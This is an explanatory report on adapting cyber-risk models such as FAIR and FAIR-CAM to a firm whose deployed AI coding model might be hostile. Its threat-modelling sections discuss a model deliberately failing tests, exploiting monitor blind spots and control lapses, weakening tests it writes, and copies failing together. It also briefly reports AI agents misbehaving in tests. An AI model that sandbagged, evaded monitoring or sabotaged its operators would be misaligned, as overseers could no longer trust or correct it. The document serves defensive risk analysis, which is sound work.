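3. Draw every factor from the ranges that this expert gave for those scores.
4. Multiply the factors to get a yearly damage, record it and start again.

Taking all the factors in a run from one expert preserves any correlation between that expert's estimates. An expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the rest, and mixing experts within a run would average out that pattern.

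### What the nine models found

With the best AI of late 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for invoice fraud by amateurs. With a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, it rose further. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

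AI appeared to lower the risk in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against a large company. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time would slow down or mislead a skilled team. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average, so part of the drop in estimated risk probably comes from the method. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

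Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were sometimes 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these estimates together, the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could solve harder tasks in addition to all the easier ones.

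The human experts made odd estimates too. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every task. Nobody has checked either group's estimates against real attacks, so the close agreement on probabilities shows only that the simulated experts resemble human ones.

### A simpler model of computer worms

Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, used far fewer factors to study one kind of attack, the worm, which is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. They estimate that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. They argue that the hardest part of making such a worm is what they call an elite exploit, which takes over widely used software remotely, with high privileges and without anybody clicking on anything.

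One risk model for worm attacks multiplies capability, willingness and damage for each class of attacker, from hobbyists to leading states. Capability is the probability that an attacker of that class could launch such an attack if it wanted to. Willingness is the probability that at least one attacker in the class would do so if able. If p is capability times willingness for one class, the probability of at least one attack in a year is one minus the product of (1 − p) over all the classes.

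Halstead and Righetti then supposed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. Under that assumption, the expected yearly damage from the first major worm rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. The first round of the survey behind these figures had only eight cybersecurity experts and 13 forecasters with strong records, and Halstead and Righetti treat the results as a guide to the order of magnitude.

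They separate capability from willingness, which suits the invented firm. If the firm sets willingness to 1, it gets the risk conditional on the model being willing to attack, which is what AI control researchers estimate.

### When the model is the attacker

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that FAIR and similar frameworks assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics. These frameworks do not account for an AI that acts by itself. Several parts of SaferAI's calculation would have to change for the invented firm.

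In the nine models, AI can raise the number of attackers by making more people capable of an attack. The firm faces one model, of which 2,000 copies may run at a time. Halstead and Righetti count China as a single attacker however many hacking teams it has, and by that rule the model is also one attacker, with its copies as its workforce. But the OC grades don't fit this attacker. They combine people, money and infrastructure because these tend to grow together in human organisations. Two thousand copies outnumber the staff of an OC5 operation but have no billion-dollar budget, legal cover or spies.

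Access makes a bigger difference. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each assumes that the stage before it has succeeded.

| Stage | Outside gang | The firm's model |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 0.3 | 1 |
| Gaining higher privileges | 0.4 | 1 |
| Reaching the production systems | 0.5 | 1 |
| Avoiding detection | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Damaging the data and its backups | 0.8 | 0.8 |
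| Whole attack | 0.019 | 0.32 |

The model is no better than the gang at hiding or at doing damage, but its attempts succeed about 17 times as often because the access the firm gave it lets it skip the first three stages of an attack. Cybench and BountyBench mostly test the skills needed to break into systems, so much of what they measure is irrelevant to this attacker. A model that scored zero on both would still have its credentials. To do damage, it would need to get a harmful change past automated tests and a reviewer, and neither benchmark tests that ability.

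Sabotage by a deployed model also has no human baseline. SaferAI's method estimates how much AI adds to attacks that already happen. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes difficult when the baseline is zero, such as for amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a 2026 paper, notes that cyber experts can draw on decades of incident data, unlike experts on biological weapons. Most of that advantage is lost here because people carried out those past attacks.

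The model would also start with information about the firm's systems, because it reads the code, the incident reports and possibly the backup procedures as part of its work. Outside attackers of any grade usually spend part of their effort finding out what is on the network, and the definition of an OC1 operation assumes that the attacker has no previous access to the organisation. A benchmark set in an unfamiliar system can't measure how much this information helps, so the firm would have to test the model on a copy of its own systems.

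Finally, a misaligned model needs no person to direct the attack. The simulated experts in SaferAI's study said the risk of arrest and the lack of infrastructure would keep attackers from making many more attempts with AI. Neither would limit a model that runs on its victim's computers. Such a model could also work much faster than people. In a test that Halstead and Righetti describe, Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote demonstration attacks for 18 of 21 newly disclosed flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The first was ready within 31 minutes of the patch's release, but Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of patches for widely used software take between two weeks and three months to install.

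Researchers have built a worm driven by a freely available AI model in an isolated virtual environment. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* explains that earlier worms could only follow the instructions they were designed with, while this one can look for different weaknesses as it spreads.

The absence of people could also make the model less effective. A human attacker can notice when the AI has misread a system and correct it. Halstead and Righetti caution that expert teams with very large computing budgets produced the Mythos results, so the same model might do worse without that support. But human attackers must also get past the AI's refusals, which would not hinder a hostile model. A score from a study of misuse could therefore be too high or too low for a model acting alone.

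### Where the percentile scale runs out

FAIR rates an attacker's capability by percentile. Suppose the firm judges that its model is equally likely to fall anywhere from the 95th to the 100th percentile of attackers. If the resistance of the firm's defences is between the 60th and 80th percentiles, vulnerability is 1, because the model's capability is always above that resistance. Vulnerability is still 1 if the firm raises the resistance to between the 85th and 95th percentiles, for the same reason.

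For the human engineers, whose capability lies between the 40th and 90th percentiles, the same improvement cuts vulnerability from 0.4 to 0.025 and the expected annual loss from $40,000 to $2,500. The firm would conclude that its new defences work very well against people but do nothing against the model. The second conclusion is an artefact of the scale. A second engineer checking each change might well catch some of the model's attempts.

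The firm could try to place its defences higher on the percentile scale. Resistance between the 90th and 100th percentiles would lower vulnerability against the model to 0.75, and resistance between the 99th and 100th would lower it to 0.1. Almost the entire useful range lies in the last few percentiles, and nobody could say with any confidence whether a review process belongs at the 97th or the 99th.

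The attacker counts in the OC table show that the top few percentiles cover very different attackers. If there are a million hobbyists, and the other grades are at the upper end of their estimates, lone professional hackers occupy roughly the 91st to the 99.9th percentiles. Criminal groups, North Korea and the United States all fall within the last tenth of a percentile. A capability "between the 95th and 100th" percentiles could therefore be that of one person with $10,000 or a state with $1 billion.

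Percentiles also stop at 100, so if the firm's model already outperforms every human attacker, a successor that is twice as good gets the same rating. The analyst could rank the model among other AI models instead, but its percentile would fall whenever a competitor released a better one, even though neither the model nor the firm had changed.

A better method is to drop the percentile and count how often the model succeeds in staged attempts. If it succeeds in 60 of 200 attempts against the old defences and 20 of 200 against the new ones (both results are invented), vulnerability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, which shows how much the new defences help. But each figure applies only to one version of the model against one set of defences, so the firm can't combine it with a capability or resistance measured elsewhere.

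### Uneven skills and sudden jumps

Another problem with using a single number for capability is that a model's skills are often at different levels. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. Writing code that exploits a flaw is a different skill, and when Anthropic asked the same model to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

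In an attack with several stages, the weakest skill can determine the outcome. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of three stages and a 1% chance at a fourth. Its average success rate across the stages is 68%, but the attack succeeds only 0.7% of the time.

This also means one improvement can remove most of the protection. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, produced 181 working exploits for the same Firefox flaws. If a new version raised only the weak stage in the example, from 1% to 90%, the chance of a successful attack would go from 0.7% to 66%. A firm that tracked the overall chance of success would have seen it rise slowly over several versions, with no warning of the jump.

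Experts did not predict the jump either. The median expert in Halstead and Righetti's survey expected AI to reach the survey's hypothetical level of help with elite exploits in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative, and find it hard to rule out that a Mythos-level model without safeguards could already provide that level of help. The invented firm should therefore measure the capability of each upgraded model it vets rather than extrapolate from earlier versions.

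Uneven skills are also a problem for SaferAI's mapping. The experts had to assume that an AI that solves a task can also solve all the easier ones, but Murray and colleagues note that different AI models may pass the tasks in different orders. Two models that share the same hardest solved task could therefore differ a good deal in what they would add to an attack.

A model's skills may be uneven but still improve together from one version to the next. Jackson and colleagues expect a model that is good at writing malware to also be good at evading detection. Ignoring this correlation can badly understate the risk. Suppose the firm thinks a new version is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of success at each of four stages, or weak, with a 10% chance at each. The average chance at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives a 6% chance of completing the attack. But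 a strong version would complete it 66% of the time and a weak one almost never, so the actual chance is 33%.

SaferAI's network captures part of this, because several factors depend on the same benchmark score and rise with it. Modelling the rest would mean estimating how each pair of factors moves together, and a model with ten factors has 45 pairs.

### Models that fail on purpose

Everything so far assumes that the model tries its best when tested. That is reasonable when the worry is human misuse, since the model has nothing to gain from a low score. It is much less reasonable for conditional risk, which assumes a hostile model. Such a model might do badly on purpose so that the firm gives it more access or checks its work less. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also worried about gaming of tests and about models that can tell when they are being tested.

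Suppose a model could succeed in 60% of staged attempts but deliberately fails half of those. The firm will then measure a success rate of 30%, and more runs won't correct the error. Such errors mostly make the model look less capable than it is, because a model can fake inability more easily than it can fake success. Barring lucky guesses and flawed tests, a success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may be deliberate, so the firm should treat the 30% as a floor.

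The firm then needs other evidence for an upper limit on the model's capability. One source is the best result by any comparable model on the same exercise. Another is the model's ordinary work, which it can't do badly for long without the firm replacing it. If the model repairs subtle faults in production every day but can't find similar faults when a tester asks it to exploit them, the firm has reason to distrust the test. The developer could also train a copy of the model on the test tasks, rewarding it for success. A large improvement after very little training would suggest that the model already had the ability, although the training may have taught the copy something new.

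In SaferAI's network, a model's failure on a task lowers the estimates for the factors that depend on that task. If the model might be hostile, failure should lower them much less, and perhaps not at all.

The simulated experts raise a related problem that Jackson and colleagues describe as circular, because AI systems would be estimating how dangerous AI systems are. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts already gave lower estimates of the total risk than the humans did. There is no evidence that they did so deliberately, but the invented firm still should not ask the model it is assessing, or a closely related model, how likely the assessed model is to succeed.

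### Whether to split the estimate so finely

Critics of SaferAI's approach doubt that multiplying so many factors makes the estimate more accurate. One suggested describing an AI to the experts in detail and asking them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. The experts could then allow for effects that the multiplication leaves out. For instance, if an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will try it, and companies that lose enough money will improve their defences.

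SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about, and cited older research in which splitting a question improved the estimates. If experts give only a total, they may each have a different scenario in mind, and nobody can see which stage accounts for the risk. The critic gave little weight to agreement on narrow questions, because experts who agree on every part but disagree about the total must disagree about how the parts fit together, and a model designed by the organisers hides that disagreement. The researchers conceded they did not know whether the accuracy gained on each factor remains once the factors are multiplied. They would like to estimate the risk both ways and check one result against the other.

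Halstead and Righetti tried both, and their results suggest that answers to the direct question depend heavily on its wording. When they asked for the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion of damage, without further help from AI, the answers implied an expected loss of roughly $1 billion to $2.4 billion a year, close to the historical average of about $1 billion. When they asked about damage from all such worms in a year, the median answers were $10 billion for forecasters and $15 billion for experts, which Halstead and Righetti consider implausibly high. A direct question seems to work better when it is about one clearly defined event.

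Their own model has only three factors per class of attacker, partly because each extra factor requires another choice by the researcher that outsiders find hard to check. Workshop participants were also sceptical of fine detail where data are poor. For the invented firm, this favours a short list of stages, limited to those it can reproduce in tests and count. The firm could also ask its experts for the overall chance that a hostile model would succeed, and treat a large gap between their estimate and the one calculated from the stages as a sign that the list is missing something.

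It is still unclear how far SaferAI's full method extends to a misaligned model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues designed it to cover loss of control as well as misuse, though they acknowledged that other fields may require adaptations (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). But in the later exchange with their critic, SaferAI's researchers said that their work on loss of control takes a very different and more qualitative approach. The invented firm has an easier task because it knows which systems the model can reach and which loss it wants to prevent. It can therefore measure how often its own defences stop the model, even if it never finds a good number for the model's general capability.

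## How to measure the strength of defences against a model

The invented firm can stage attempts to measure how often its defences as a whole stop the model, but these don't show how much each defence contributes, or what would happen in a week when one was out of order. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025) is a standard for working this out. It measures each security control in ordinary units such as hours and percentages, so the analyst no longer has to place the defences on a scale of attackers. According to the FAIR Institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM*, measuring controls this way is more reliable than comparing capability with resistance, and easier to support with evidence.

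### What each security control does

FAIR-CAM sorts security controls by how they affect risk. Loss event controls directly prevent, detect or respond to losses. Variance management controls keep other controls working. Decision support controls, such as clear policies and accurate data, help people make choices that fit the organisation's aims.

Of the three ways of preventing a loss in FAIR, avoidance lowers contact frequency, deterrence lowers the probability of action, and resistance lowers the chance that an action leads to a loss. In principle, any one of the three can prevent a loss on its own.

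Detection requires all three of its parts: recording the evidence, checking the record, and recognising harmful activity in it. The FAIR Institute measures recording and recognising as probabilities, and checking as the time between checks. Response depends on detection. It includes ending the attack and restoring normal work, both measured in time, and reducing the cost, measured in money.

Whether detection and response help also depends on the speed of the attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that the firm's logs record 95% of the model's harmful actions and its monitor recognises 80% of those, or 76% overall. If the firm checks the logs every hour and needs 20 minutes to stop the model, it can interrupt an attack that corrupts data over several days, but usually not one that deletes a database in two minutes. Detecting the deletion still lets the firm start the recovery sooner.

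### How lapses weaken a defence

The FAIR Institute judges a security control by its capability, coverage and reliability. Capability is how well the control does its job when it works as designed, coverage is how much of the organisation it protects, and reliability is the chance that it works when needed. Reliability falls short of 100% because software goes out of date and people change settings. For a control that either works fully or not at all, the FAIR Institute multiplies its effectiveness when working by its reliability, which it calculates as:

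reliability = (1 − VF / 365)<sup>VD</sup>

VF is the number of lapses a year and VD is the length of each lapse in days. VF / 365 is the chance that a lapse begins on any given day, so the formula gives the chance that none began in the last VD days. One lapse a year lasting 36 days gives a reliability of about 91%. Shortening the lapse to 7 days raises the reliability to 98%.

The institute's worked example is a web application firewall, which filters the traffic reaching a website. Without it, an imaginary company has a 10% chance each year of a $10 million loss. The firewall stops every attack while it works, but it lapses twice a year. Staff check it only every 90 days, so a lapse lasts 45 days on average. Its reliability is therefore 78%, and it cuts the chance of a loss to about 2%, which reduces the expected loss by $800,000 a year. By the same formula, weekly checks would shorten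 the average lapse to three and a half days and cut the chance of a loss to about 0.2%, reducing the expected loss by another $200,000 a year.

The formula assumes that an attack is equally likely on any day. This is reasonable for criminals who scan the internet at random, but a model that works inside the firm may be able to see when a defence is down. Suppose a defence lapses twice a year on average and a hostile model needs only one lapse. If the lapses are independent, about 86% of years contain at least one. A defence that is 78% reliable against randomly timed attacks would then hold for the whole year only about 14% of the time. Against such a model, the firm gains more from preventing lapses than from shortening them, unless it can make them too short for the model to exploit.

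Partial coverage causes a similar problem. The FAIR Institute warns that protecting half of an organisation's systems does not cut its vulnerability to 50% if the attacker probes several of them. An attacker who tries five systems at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one without protection. A model that maintains the systems may already have information about which ones are unprotected.

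### A simulated hospital

*Control Physiology* (2026) presents the first agent-based model of FAIR-CAM, a simulation in which each part of the system follows its own rules and interacts with the others. In the model, security controls gradually drift out of their proper settings, the controls that monitor them can also degrade, and staff have limited time for repairs. The researchers simulated a ransomware attack on a hospital 1,000 times and recorded the chain of causes behind every loss.

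The controls' effectiveness in the simulation differed from the result of FAIR-CAM's formula by about 17%, mainly because changes outside the hospital could degrade several controls at once. The gap grew in proportion to how often such changes happened, and disappeared when each control drifted only on its own.

When staff time for repairs fell below a threshold somewhere between five and ten engineer-hours a month, faults arrived faster than staff could fix them, and the expected loss rose to about 2.8 times its previous level. A single degraded monitoring control also allowed unnoticed faults to build up in all the controls it was supposed to check.

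These results come from a computer model, and nobody has compared them with losses at a real hospital. The researchers expect the same patterns in other settings because the patterns follow from how FAIR-CAM connects its parts, but the threshold is specific to their scenario. The invented firm would have its own threshold and could fall below it by cutting its engineering staff after deploying the AI model. The firm would then be tempted to let the AI model do the repairs.

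### The defences around a deployed model

The firm can describe its main defences against the model in FAIR-CAM's terms. Some defences have more than one function, and the function can depend on when the defence acts.

| Defence | Function | What the firm could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Avoidance or resistance | Share of systems each copy can reach, and share of forbidden commands refused |
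| Isolation | Avoidance | Reduction in the model's contact with production |
| Monitoring | Detection, or resistance if it can block an action | Share of staged attempts flagged, and time to an alert |
| Human review | Resistance before a change goes live, detection afterwards | Share of planted harmful changes that reviewers reject |
| Shutdown | Ending the attack | Time from an alert until every copy has stopped |

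Decision support also affects how strong a defence is. A reviewer whose bonus depends on approving changes quickly has a reason to reject fewer of them. Staff without a clear rule on when to stop the model may wait too long after an alert.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that monitoring can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. AISI adds that many of the techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work. OpenAI uses an AI monitor on its internal coding agents. According to OpenAI figures reported by SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and none in real use reached the highest alert level.

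OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. But employees probably report the incidents that are easiest to notice, so the monitor may do worse on others. OpenAI would learn more by planting harmful actions, some harder to spot than others, and counting how many the monitor catches. Faster monitoring could eventually let OpenAI check actions before they happen. OpenAI should record this as a change in the monitor's function, because a monitor that can block an action lowers vulnerability as well as the size of a loss.

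*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), a simulation study based on the Hugging Face attack, compares combinations of defences. With weak defences, 2.50% of simulated runs ended in an incident outside the agent's environment. Network isolation alone lowered this to 1.87%, monitoring alone to 1.09%, and layered defences to 0.30%, an 88% reduction. The paper presents the benefit of layering as a result within its own simulation, so the firm shouldn't treat the 88% as a forecast. The simulation also suggests that monitoring should become stricter as an agent becomes more capable. A firm that upgrades its AI model without changing its monitoring may therefore be worse protected than before.

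### When the model maintains its own defences

FAIR-CAM counts people as security controls, for instance when an employee spots a phishing email or a manager cancels old permissions. A model that takes over engineers' work may also take over their security duties, such as writing the tests that check its own changes, updating the monitoring software's settings and reviewing code. The analyst would then have to list the same model as both the threat agent and one of the defences.

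Wan's *Taming Agentic AI risks with FAIR-CAM* applies the standard to AI agents by looking for variance in their decisions, as an organisation would with any control that might drift. Wan points out that disagreeing with an agent's decision isn't enough to show that something has gone wrong. This approach suits a model that is unreliable but not hostile. The FAIR Institute says that controls lapse mostly because the person making a change didn't know what the organisation expected, couldn't do it, or chose not to. Better instructions and tools help with the first two causes, but a hostile model would choose to let the control lapse, possibly as a step in its attack.

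If the model wrote the firm's tests, their resistance strength would depend on whether the model was hostile. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is hostile, and that the tests stop 90% of harmful changes if it is not, but only half of the model's own harmful changes if it is. The average strength of the tests is 88%, so multiplying the averages gives a 0.6% chance (5% × 12%) of a hostile change getting through. The correct figure is 2.5% (5% × 50%), about four times as high. Checking how well the tests catch ordinary mistakes might not expose the error, since a hostile model could leave the tests weak only where it planned to act.

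Something similar could happen without any hostility. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes how a coding agent's work gradually enters the material used to judge it. After some months, the tests, the documentation and the record of what counts as normal increasingly reflect the agent's judgement. Reviewers also receive each change with the agent's explanation, which may influence what they look for. An upgrade can cause the problem suddenly, because the defences are still tuned to the old model.

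The analysis relies on public documents and an idealised account of how people work, so it identifies possible weaknesses but does not measure them. It also assumes that every part of the system works as well as it can under imperfect conditions. A model that deliberately adapted to its monitoring would violate that assumption and could make these weaknesses worse.

The firm can restore some independence by keeping the permission system, the logs and the shutdown controls out of the model's control. It could also have people write a tenth of the tests and hide those from the model. If harmful changes began to pass the model's tests much more often than the hidden ones, the firm would know that the model's tests had weakened. Paying engineers for this work would reduce what the firm saves by using the model.

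### Layers that fail together

Most organisations rely on several layers of defence so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose a firm uses automated tests, an AI monitor and a reviewer, and each misses 10% of harmful changes. If they fail independently, 0.1% of harmful changes get past all three. If they always fail on the same changes, 10% get through and the second and third layers add nothing.

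Engineers call failures that share one cause common-cause failures, and these can matter even when they are rare. In the middle row of this table, a fifth of each layer's failures come from a cause that all three layers share, and the rest are independent. The costs assume the firm's usual $5 million loss.

| How the layers fail | Attempts that get through | Expected loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|
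| Independently | 0.1% | $5,000 |
| One-fifth of failures shared | 2.1% | $103,000 |
| Always together | 10% | $500,000 |

An AI monitor is likely to share faults with the model it watches, especially if it is built on that model. For example, both may have learned to treat the same unsafe database commands as safe. The model would then make a harmful change by mistake, and the monitor would approve it.

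Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false statement. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared faults. The test covered 15 models with downloadable weights and used five sets of statements. In one version, errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. At those correlations, two checkers that each miss 10% of problems would both miss about 4.2% of problems if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they came from different families, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

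This suggests that a monitor from another vendor, which Martin and Mercer recommend, is less valuable than it sounds. In the actual tests, switching to a different family lowered the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. Accuracy mattered at least as much. If the firm kept the same family but halved one checker's error rate to 5%, and the correlation stayed at 0.36, the share that both missed would fall to about 2.9%. Adding more monitors may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite research in which a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

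The models in these tests judged fixed statements, and none was trying to deceive another. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more closely correlated when one model checks another's writing. A hostile model might also look for changes that its monitor would miss, so the firm should treat these correlations as likely underestimates.

### What a firm can do with a model but not a person

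The firm can estimate how closely its layers' failures are correlated by sending the same staged attempts through all three layers and counting how often they all fail. Out of 300 attempts, an average of 0.3 would get through if the layers failed independently, about six if they had one-fifth of their failures in common, and 30 if they always failed together. Unlike an engineer, the model can start each attempt with no memory of the previous ones. The count covers only the kinds of attempt that the firm stages, though, and a hostile model may deliberately fail some of them.

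Repeated questioning can also reveal errors when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers showed up as contradictions. The firm could ask its monitor in separate sessions whether a change is safe and whether it is unsafe, but this would miss cases where the monitor is consistently wrong.

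Another advantage is that the model works on a computer, so the firm can record almost everything it does, provided the model can't alter the logs. An engineer plotting sabotage might discuss it only in person, which would leave no record.

Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, which gives a monitor evidence of plans that an employee would keep private. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found in AISI's tests that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

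Gorbett and colleagues trained probes, simple programs that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. Two probes accepted the same false statement 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the models' written answers. The improvement came entirely from greater accuracy, and the probes' errors were at least as closely correlated as those in the written answers. A probe could therefore be a good layer of defence, but the firm shouldn't assume that it fails independently of the other layers. To use a probe, the firm needs access to the model's internals, which it may not have if it rents the model from a developer.

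When a test reveals bad behaviour, the developer can retrain the model and replace every copy at once, whereas an employer can discipline or retrain one employee but has no comparable way to correct 200 employees. However, the retrained model may have learned to behave well only in situations like the test, and like any new version it needs vetting again.

Finally, the firm can stop the model while it repairs a defence, which it can't do with outside criminals. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed the design of the tests before resuming most of its evaluations.

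The invented firm could make this automatic by letting the model run only while a separate program confirms that each defence is working. If the program detected each lapse within an hour, two lapses a year would expose the firm for at most two hours, instead of the 90 days in the firewall example. The firm would lose some working time at every lapse, and it would have to keep the model from maintaining the checking program.

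## Why copies of one adaptive attacker break the multiplication

The invented firm can estimate attempts, vulnerability and loss separately, but multiplying them requires a further assumption. The Open Group states that the Open FAIR factors are "assumed to be independently identically distributed". Two factors are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. "Identically distributed" can't literally apply to a frequency and a cost, because they have different units. It makes more sense for repeated draws of one factor, where each attempt and each year has the same odds as the last.

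The Monte Carlo simulation draws frequency and vulnerability separately and treats each loss as independent of the others. This is a fair approximation for burglars who have never met. A misaligned model can violate both assumptions, because its copies can act for the same reason and it can look at the defences before deciding what to attack.

### One cause behind many copies

In an invented example, 1,000 copies of the model each handle a different customer's data, and each copy has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.001 × $1 million, or $1 million a year, whether or not the copies influence one another.

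If the copies are independent, the chance of a year with no losses is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Most other years bring between one and three losses. Annual losses reach $10 million about once in nine million years.

Now suppose that one shared state, such as a goal the model acquired in training, determines whether all the copies cause a loss or none do. In 99.9% of years, none do. In the other 0.1%, all 1,000 do, and the losses total $1 billion. A firm with $20 million in reserve would survive almost any year in the independent case. In the shared case, it has a 0.1% chance of ruin each year, with no smaller losses beforehand as a warning.

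A report that gives only the expected loss would be identical in the two cases. The usual simulation wouldn't show the difference either, because it draws losses from a Poisson distribution, and even 100,000 simulated years would almost certainly include none that cost more than $9 million.

Even a small shared risk makes an extreme loss much more likely. If one-tenth of each copy's risk comes from a shared cause and the rest is independent, the chance of a year without loss rises from 37% to 41%. The firm would need centuries of records to notice that difference, but its chance of losing $1 billion in a year rises from practically zero to one in 10,000.

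A shared cause also changes how the firm should respond to a first incident. If the copies are independent, sabotage by one leaves the risk from each of the other 999 at 0.1%. If one shared state determines what all the copies do, the other 999 will follow, so the firm should pause every copy at once, even though it would be unlikely to suspend 999 employees because one had misbehaved. If only one-tenth of the risk is shared, the first incident almost always involves a single copy. Such incidents happen about 0.9 times a year and the shared cause occurs once in 10,000 years, so the chance that the others will follow is about 1 in 9,000. The expected further loss is still about $110,000, which a timely pause could prevent.

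The $1 billion figure assumes that the copies work on separate systems. If they all worked on one database, the second deletion would add little to the cost of the first. Insurers and AI developers are more exposed because the same model may work for thousands of their clients. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), by researchers at the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, simulates three ways several models could make errors at the same time. It finds substantial combined risks, particularly among models that share algorithms, training data or an underlying foundation model.

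### How alike the copies are

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they share any misalignment that training produced. They may also receive the same instructions, and the same upgrade on the same day. They still won't always act the same way, because their tasks differ and a model's output is partly random. In Lynch and colleagues' fictional laboratory, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 interfered with the work in some runs and left it alone in others.

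Researchers have measured how closely copies agree in their mistakes, though not in sabotage. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) put ten AI agents in a simulated market where they bet on the answers to 50 questions. Agents running on the same model had errors with a correlation of 0.68. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent forecasters that n agents are worth:

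effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten copies provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same formula, 1,000 copies provide about as much as 1.5, so copies beyond the first few add almost no new information. The ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than an agent working alone (70.2%).

In the same experiment, some agents had instructions to bet against the truth, and their errors correlated negatively with those of the honest agents. Different instructions can therefore make copies with identical weights behave differently. This matters most for hijacking. A criminal who plants instructions in one bug report may hijack only the copy that reads it, whereas instructions in a manual that every copy reads could hijack them all.

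The firm might try to break the link by dividing the work between vendors, but mixing vendors only slightly reduced shared faults in AI monitors, and other evidence also suggests limited benefit. In the prediction market, agents on different models still had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent agents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is. It recommends measuring how similarly the models behave and checking that measure against actual joint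 failures.

Human programmers also make correlated mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a classic experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would allow, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five AI coding agents using 23 models, and again found substantial overlap in the failures.

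The points above concern mistakes. Dividing the work between two vendors' models might protect the firm better against sabotage than against error, because the models could pick up the same false belief from the same web pages and still have different goals. No one has confirmed this by measurement. One reason to doubt it is that vendors may align their models with similar training techniques, which may fail under the same conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examined a sample of techniques for such shared failures and called for research to favour techniques that are unlikely to fail together with the leading ones.

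### An attacker that picks its target

Even a single copy breaks the multiplication if it can choose which system to attack. Suppose the firm has ten systems, and an attack has a 1% chance of success on each of the first nine and a 50% chance on the tenth. An attacker that picks a system at random succeeds 5.9% of the time, the average of the ten, while one that picks the weakest succeeds 50% of the time.

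The two cases also call for different spending:

| Change to the defences | Random attack succeeds | Chosen attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 50% |
| Make the nine strong systems impenetrable | 5.0% | 50% |
| Cut the weak system's vulnerability to 10% | 1.9% | 10% |
| Cut it to 1%, like the rest | 1.0% | 1% |

The model can do much better than chance with limited information. If it identifies the weak system half the time and otherwise guesses, it succeeds in 28% of attempts. If ten copies each attack a different system, at least one succeeds 54% of the time, even without any information about which system is weak.

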